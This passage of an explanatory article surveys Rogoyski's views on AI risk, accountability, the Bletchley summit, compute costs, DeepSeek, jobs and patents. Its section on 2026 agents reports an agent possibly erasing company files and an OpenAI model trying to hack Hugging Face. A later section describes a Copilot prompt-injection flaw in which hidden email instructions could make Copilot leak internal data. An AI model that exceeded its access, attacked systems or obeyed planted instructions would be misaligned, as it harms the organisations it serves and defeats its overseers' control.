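Rogoyski's comments partly answer these critics. The dangers he described in May 2023 mostly involved jobs, markets and false information, and he pointed out that none of them required superintelligence. He returned to false information in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to survey of tech experts on concerns of AI deepfakes*, where he said it was almost inevitable that people would use faked material in many of the 2024 elections. Commenting on Sunak's speech, he warned against mixing messages about existential threats with those about economic opportunity, and said the government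 should be clear about both.

He did not address Aitken's point about who benefits from the warnings. But in the March interview he had already made much the same demand for human accountability, and had also argued for taking loss of control seriously. A rule that holds a company's managers responsible for an unsafe model would apply whether the model discriminated against job applicants or escaped its operators' control.

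Nicole Wheeler, a researcher at the University of Birmingham who studies biological risks, was concerned about both kinds of harm. Commenting on Sunak's speech, she said governments had already fallen behind on AI's concrete harms and must not fall behind on existential threats too. But officials have limited time, and writing rules on biased hiring software takes different expertise from testing whether a model could help make a weapon. Aitken's criticism is strongest when a government funds the testing and neglects the rules, which is roughly what the Lords committee thought Britain had done.

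### Who should answer for mistakes?

Rogoyski distrusts technology companies mainly because of their incentives. His interviewer asked why anyone should trust companies like Microsoft and Google, and listed past failures including the Post Office's Horizon system and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Rogoyski said organisations had an unfortunate record of making decisions based on profit, the race to be first and the wish to dominate a market. He thought Microsoft might have pushed ahead too aggressively. He also credited the companies with doing a lot of good, including making many organisations more productive.

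He had seen some of this behaviour first-hand in the failed computing contracts that Charteris advised on. Two of the firm's expert witnesses worked on the long court case between the broadcaster BSkyB and its IT supplier EDS. He recalled "over-promising and wild claims" from such disputes, with sales staff offering one thing and engineers delivering another.

A company under pressure to launch an AI product first has a reason to shorten its testing. If the product then causes harm, the black box problem makes it hard to show which decision caused it. The people who shortened the testing can say that nobody could have predicted what the model would do, so they have less reason to be careful next time. Rogoyski wanted identifiable people to be responsible for mistakes so that companies would take "a more considered approach".

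Horizon shows that opaque AI is only part of the problem. The Horizon system was conventional accounting software from Fujitsu, and engineers could trace its faults. The Post Office still prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls the system had wrongly reported, while insisting that it was reliable. Making AI easier to explain would do little if a company could keep the explanation to itself.

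Rogoyski did not say who should be responsible or what penalty they should face. One possible approach is used in British banking. Since 2016, banks have had to name the senior manager responsible for each main part of the business, and regulators can penalise that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Under a similar rule for AI, investigators could ask whether the manager had ordered proper tests, read the results and acted on warnings, without needing to know why the model had made a particular error.

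Others have suggested related measures. The pause letter's signatories wanted legal liability for harm caused by AI. Rashik Parmar, then chief executive of BCS, the professional body for computing, told the Science Media Centre that everyone in a high-stakes AI job should hold a professional licence, and that chief executives should be as accountable as their technical staff. Without the second condition, a company might blame an engineer for a launch date its board had set.

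### The Bletchley summit

Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute in his speech of 26 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. He also said the government would not "rush to regulate" a technology it did not yet understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this view too bleak in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), because researchers had already learned a great deal about how AI works and what it does to society.

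Rogoyski welcomed the new institute, especially its plan to publish its evaluations. He told the Science Media Centre that its success would depend on getting access to models from the United States, China and elsewhere, evaluating them quickly and influencing how companies released them around the world. He said hundreds of organisations had published principles for AI but had made very little progress in putting them into practice, and he hoped the institute would work on this.

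His last test is the hardest for a British body to pass, because an institute that finds a dangerous fault can publish its findings but cannot make an American company delay a launch.

At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to work together on the risks of frontier AI. Rogoyski welcomed it but said it fell short of "binding arrangements" that would control the kind of AI companies were developing. He feared that AI would have advanced further by the time the new British and American safety institutes had learned how to operate. He agreed with Věra Jourová, who represented the EU, that governments should consider risks and benefits together. He wanted both technical and legal controls, ideally under an international agreement.

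Robert Trager of the University of Oxford similarly criticised the countries for agreeing on principles without a plan for cooperating, and said voluntary regulation would very likely be insufficient. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was more encouraged, because countries as different as Kenya, China and the United States had agreed that frontier AI posed serious risks. But he and his colleagues had also found that the safety policies six leading companies published before the summit lacked important details.

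### AI agents in 2026

By early 2026 people had begun using OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In comments carried by DESIblitz, Rogoyski warned that an agent with high-level access to a computer might delete or rewrite files, a more ordinary way to lose control of AI. A few missing emails might not matter, he said, "but what if your AI erases the company accounts?"

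Later that year an OpenAI model tried to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AIhub (2026) asked a group of researchers whether it was fair to call such systems "rogue". Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University thought it was, in some sense. He compared them to a program that damages a computer's files before anyone can stop it, and to old viruses that are probably still circulating on the internet.

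Aitken said in 2023 that AI systems "do what they are programmed to do". That is harder to defend now, but her insistence on human responsibility still applies, since people decide what an agent can access. The OpenClaw warning and the Hugging Face case support Rogoyski's general concern about control more than his particular account of how superintelligence might arise, because neither involves AI systems designing their successors. They also suggest some immediate precautions, such as limiting an agent's access, keeping backups and requiring a person to approve anything irreversible.

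His demand for named accountability is harder to meet with AI agents. If an agent erases a company's accounts, the fault may lie with the model's developer, the maker of the tool that let it act, the employee who gave it access or the manager who allowed its use. A rule that named only the developer would miss a careless employer, but the developer would have little reason to fix the model if the rule named only the employer.

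## What does he expect AI to do to competition, jobs and society?

In 2023 Rogoyski expected a few very large companies to dominate the most advanced AI because almost nobody else could pay for it. He also expected AI to change some kinds of work faster than people could adapt. By 2025 he worried more specifically that companies were saving money by not hiring graduates and would later run short of experienced staff.

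### The cost of the largest models

Rogoyski told Archives of IT that the largest language models were out of reach for almost everyone except "hyperscalers" such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose huge data centres other companies rent. He supported this with OpenAI's figures on computing, which give a 300,000-fold increase and a doubling every three and a half months. The two figures cannot both hold over ten years.

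The ten years were the mistake. OpenAI published its analysis in 2018, and it covered only the period from 2012 to late 2017.

Growth continued after 2017, though more slowly. The Lords committee's 2024 report put the increase over a decade at 55 million-fold, which is nearly 26 doublings, or one every 4.7 months or so. Rogoyski therefore overstated the pace, and his ten-year total was too low by a factor of about 180.

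Computing also became cheaper, but not by nearly enough to offset this. Rogoyski cited Moore's law as a doubling of computing power every eighteen months. If the price of a calculation had halved at the same rate, it would have fallen about 100-fold in ten years. A model that needed 55 million times as many calculations would still have cost about 550,000 times as much to train, so his conclusion holds despite the arithmetic error.

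In August 2023 Rogoyski recalled reading a paper that said academics had built about 75% of the world's major AI systems ten years earlier and now built 4%. He was speaking to Santos, Ruh and Milliken in *Democratizing AI for an Inclusive Society*, an episode of their podcast on accessibility. He said governments had led the space and nuclear programmes of the 1950s and 1960s but had since ceded leadership in technology to large companies. He thought universities could still study questions the companies might neglect, such as safety and the future of work, and look for ways to make AI use less electricity.

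### DeepSeek and the open models

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that could compete with the best American ones. The University of Sydney's *DeepSeek* (2025) gives the reported cost of training V3, the model R1 is built on, as about $5.58 million. If a hedge fund's laboratory could build such a model, Rogoyski's list of companies able to afford one was too short.

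Rogoyski did not comment in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new AI Chatbot DeepSeek*. Lukasz Piwek of the University of Bath, who did, contrasted DeepSeek's budget of about $6 million with the tens of billions that American firms spend, and said the company had used about 2,000 Nvidia chips for 55 days.

That contrast compares the cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies. Piwek's figures come to about 2.6 million hours of chip time at a little over $2 an hour. That is roughly the price of renting such a chip, so the total can include little for salaries, failed experiments or buying hardware. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds also pointed out that nobody had independently confirmed the cost.

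The other academics disagreed about how much had changed. Neil Lawrence of the University of Cambridge thought the large firms had been buying computing power instead of doing hard intellectual work, and he expected newcomers to produce the next big advances. Deepak Padmanabhan of Queen's University Belfast welcomed DeepSeek's openness but said anyone who used its code to build their own model would still need large datasets and "tremendous computational power".

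Investors at first saw the news as a threat to the companies selling that power. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, wiping about $600 billion off its value, according to Investment Week's *Deep Dive*. They rose 55% over the next twelve months. Share prices have many causes, but one would not expect this rise if cheap training had ended the demand for expensive chips.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone with a powerful enough computer could run it. Rogoyski had noticed this trend in 2023, when he told Santos and colleagues that Meta's decision to allow commercial use of its open Llama models was "a big change". He said Alibaba had done the same, and saw both releases as part of the contest to become the dominant platform.

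DeepSeek has continued to release model weights. According to Willison, in *35 posts tagged "deepseek"*, the weights are available for the April 2026 version of V4 Pro and the July version of V4 Flash, though the company at first offered the August version of V4 Pro only as an online service. A university that downloads such a model pays to run it but not to train it, though the university still depends on DeepSeek being willing to release the next one.

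Rogoyski's claim therefore holds better for building the leading models than for using good ones. Similarly, his 2026 paper with Woodward advises Britain to run frontier models locally but not to compete directly with the countries that build them.

### Why Britain has few technology giants

Rogoyski attributes Britain's lack of large technology companies mainly to culture. He told Archives of IT that young Americans look up to technology entrepreneurs like rock stars, while British teenagers would rather be footballers or YouTube influencers. He had played guitar in bands and wanted to be a rock star, and hardly anyone he knew talked about starting a computer company. He agreed that British banks and investors also behave differently, but thought the shortage of people willing to try starting companies explained much of the problem.

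He had worked for three small companies, none of which still exists, and said it took a brave person to start one.

His explanation may account for a shortage of founders, but not for the sale of successful British companies to foreign buyers. DeepMind's ambitious founders sold their London AI company to Google in 2014. The Japanese investor SoftBank bought Arm, the Cambridge company whose chip designs are in nearly all smartphones, in 2016, and Arm listed its shares in New York in 2023. More admiration for entrepreneurs would not have kept either company British-owned. Their owners also needed a reason to refuse the offer, such as British investors willing to fund years of further growth.

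### Was Microsoft more at risk than Google?

The day before the 2023 interview, someone asked Rogoyski whether Google was in danger because Microsoft and Amazon appeared to be ahead in AI. He thought Microsoft was probably at greater risk, because it had pushed forward so aggressively that it might not be able to deliver what it had promised at a price customers could afford.

He imagined businesses widely adopting Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and a company's confidential information then ending up on the internet. Customers would ask how Microsoft could have backed such an immature product so heavily. He thought Amazon might be sensible to keep quieter.

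In June 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have led to something close to this. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, and Copilot might follow them and send out internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Rogoyski had identified a real weakness, but this case did not cause the public disaster he feared.

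He was right not to dismiss Google. In May 2025 it launched AI Mode, a conversational form of search, at first only in the United States (Electronic Specifier, *Google introduces AI Mode sparking a change in conversation*). A year later, Google rebuilt its entire search engine around a newer version of its Gemini model, according to McGill University's *Experts* (2026). But this also exposes Google to the danger he saw for Microsoft, because its best-known product now depends on a technology that can present mistakes as fact.

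### Search, bias and a single view of the world

The University of Surrey published Rogoyski's commentary "Google's AI Mode changes how we search – but at what cost?" on 21 May 2025. Two years earlier, he had told Santos and colleagues that generative AI might distort people's picture of the world without any killer robots, and asked, "where do I get my information, my truth from?"

AI search makes that question more pressing because a model that combines two newspapers' reports into one answer may hide a disagreement that readers could see from a list of links. Readers also have less reason to open either original.

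The model's training data can also affect the answer. In the 2023 interview, Rogoyski said that the discussion site Reddit, for example, contained some fairly extreme writing, and that developers could not yet build large models without such material. In *AI's growing impact on jobs and the coming talent void*, Rogoyski (2025) extended the point from individual prejudices to whole cultures. He feared a kind of "cultural imperialism", in which people use AI to analyse, report and teach from a Western point of view built into it by a few Silicon Valley companies. Languages and histories that those companies neglect would become less prominent, and societies might drift towards a "monoculture".

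DeepSeek offers an alternative to Silicon Valley, but it isn't neutral. Cohn told the Science Media Centre that DeepSeek could not generate answers that broke Chinese government policies, and that nobody outside the company knew what biases its unpublished training data contained. Competition may give people a choice between models with different biases. A country can at least train an open model further in its own language and history, though the model will retain much of what it learned earlier.

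### Who owns what a machine invents?

The same training data raises a question about copyright, which Rogoyski left to the courts. He accepted that people had shown that some models draw on specific protected works. He also compared the way the largest models create to the way people write and draw from experience.

He was more definite about inventions, telling Archives of IT that intellectual property law was "inadequate for the age of creative machines" and needed new thinking internationally. His example was patent applications by a Surrey colleague, the law professor Ryan Abbott, for packaging that a computer program had designed. He recalled that the applications had succeeded in South Africa and Australia and that the UK Patent Office was taking the case to the Supreme Court.

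Several details were wrong. The applicant was Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist whom Abbott's team represented. He named his program, DABUS, as the sole inventor, not a co-inventor. South Africa did grant a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an application meets all the legal requirements. An Australian judge ruled in Thaler's favour that year, but a higher court unanimously reversed the decision in April 2022, almost a year before the interview. In Britain it was Thaler who appealed to the Supreme Court, after the Patent Office and two lower courts had ruled against him.

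The Supreme Court rejected Thaler's appeal in December 2023. It held that under the Patents Act 1977 an inventor must be a person, and that owning the machine, DABUS, did not entitle him to a patent. The judges left it to others to decide whether the law should protect inventions that machines make by themselves. They also said the result might have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

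This partly supports Rogoyski. An applicant who honestly says that a machine did all the inventing cannot get a British patent but may get one by claiming a larger part in the work, so the law gives applicants a reason to exaggerate their contribution. But most companies that use AI in research have engineers who set the problem and choose among the results, and can still name them as inventors.

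### Jobs and the "talent void"

In March 2023 Rogoyski said ChatGPT had made people realise that AI could take their jobs, while others were already using it to work faster. By August he was more alarmed, telling Santos and colleagues that some business sectors "in 12 months, probably won't exist" because people would use generative AI to replace them.

Rogoyski had been talking to a young video production company that used to spend two weeks preparing sample videos for a possible client. Its competitors now used AI to do this in a day, and the company did not know how to respond. A photography student had also asked him whether there was any point in finishing a degree. He said yes, because there would still be demand for creative people who learned to use the new tools.

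The twelve-month forecast was too strong. He did not name the sectors, and it is hard to think of one that had vanished by August 2024. His examples better support the narrower claim that AI can quickly ruin a particular way of making money. If rivals can prepare a pitch in a day, clients will not wait two weeks for one, however good it is. The video company could adopt the same tools, but it might earn less for each pitch and need fewer people.

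By September 2025 Rogoyski was more cautious about such forecasts. Commenting on a Microsoft study of which occupations AI would affect most, he said it agreed with earlier studies that nurses and mechanics were relatively safe while interpreters and sales assistants were not. But he said these studies compare AI's abilities with jobs as they are now and cannot show how the jobs will change. He thought AI might replace a simple sales call, but a complicated sale would still need a person who understood the customer. He said educated workers faced a high risk of replacement but were also the most likely to adapt and create new kinds of work.

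Rogoyski was most concerned about graduates. He said companies were taking an "AI dividend" by automating junior work instead of hiring people to do it, and that this would create a "talent void" when they later needed experts and leaders. He asked how anyone could become an editor without having had to write.

Suppose an accountancy firm that normally hires twenty graduates a year hires ten and gives the remaining work to AI. It saves ten salaries without dismissing anyone. Eight years later, it has at most ten people from that year ready for senior posts, rather than up to twenty. It can recruit from its rivals, unless they also cut graduate hiring.

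The argument depends on the firm still needing as many senior accountants. If AI can do much of their work by then, ten may be enough. But somebody would still have to notice when the AI was wrong, and Rogoyski feared that people who relied on it would gradually lose the ability to challenge it. That would make the accountability he wants hard to achieve, because a manager cannot responsibly approve work that nobody in the firm can check.

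The Lords committee's 2024 finding of no plausible evidence of imminent mass unemployment does not contradict this. In the accountancy example, unemployment would hardly change at first, and the ten people not hired might find other work. A fall in graduate recruitment would not be enough to prove Rogoyski right either, because firms have other reasons to hire fewer people, such as the British government's April 2025 increase in the tax employers pay on wages. Better evidence would be junior posts falling faster than senior ones in the occupations that use AI most, with no similar change elsewhere.

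### What happens to universities?

Rogoyski expects education to be among the sectors that AI changes most. He told Archives of IT that after 30 years in industry he saw universities as businesses, though many of his colleagues did not. Most of their income comes from students' fees and accommodation. The pandemic had brought online teaching forward by years, so Surrey might soon compete with universities in China and India as well as those nearby. Employers were also starting to prefer short courses that taught just enough for a particular job.

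AI adds to that pressure because it can do part of the teaching. In his 2025 commentary, Rogoyski described personal AI mentors that would answer even the silliest questions and adapt explanations to each student. He thought they were arguably better suited than people to helping students learn by rote. He did not expect universities to be run entirely by AI, because students also gain from learning among their peers and hearing from leading thinkers.

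He works for a university, so he has an interest in that conclusion. It also doesn't solve the financial problem, because students may value the company of their peers and still refuse to pay full fees if an AI mentor provides most of the instruction.

### Who gets left out

In 2023, an interviewer told Rogoyski that computers had automated much of the back-office work in banks and that banks now employed fewer women. Rogoyski replied by talking about the shortage of women in technology. He said that a workforce with 15% women was not unusual at the companies he knew, and called this a huge waste of talent. He said racial diversity was better, at least at his university. He thought stereotypes put girls off computing as early as primary school, and his institute was studying the causes with companies and local government in Surrey.

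This did not really answer the point about banks. Persuading more girls to study computing will not help a woman whose office job disappears next year. Women hold most administrative and secretarial jobs in Britain, and Rogoyski said in 2025 that companies were aiming their AI projects at low-experience administrative work. This suggests that what the interviewer had described could happen again with AI, even if primary schools get more girls interested in computing.

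He has said more about how AI could help people whom technology serves badly. He told Santos and colleagues that digital media fail to reach a "double-digit percentage" of people, who may miss health information and education as well as entertainment. The institute had held a workshop with a bank, a local council and the BBC, and was bidding for money to train PhD students to work on the problem.

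Media companies usually make a programme for the main audience and add subtitles or other aids afterwards. Rogoyski wanted AI tools that would let producers create different versions as they worked, perhaps with a simpler story or less visual clutter for some neurodivergent viewers. He did not want to treat these viewers as a separate group, since everyone has preferences about how they take in information. The students would work in teams that mixed psychologists and performers with computer scientists. The institute wanted people with accessibility needs to tell them which problems to solve first.
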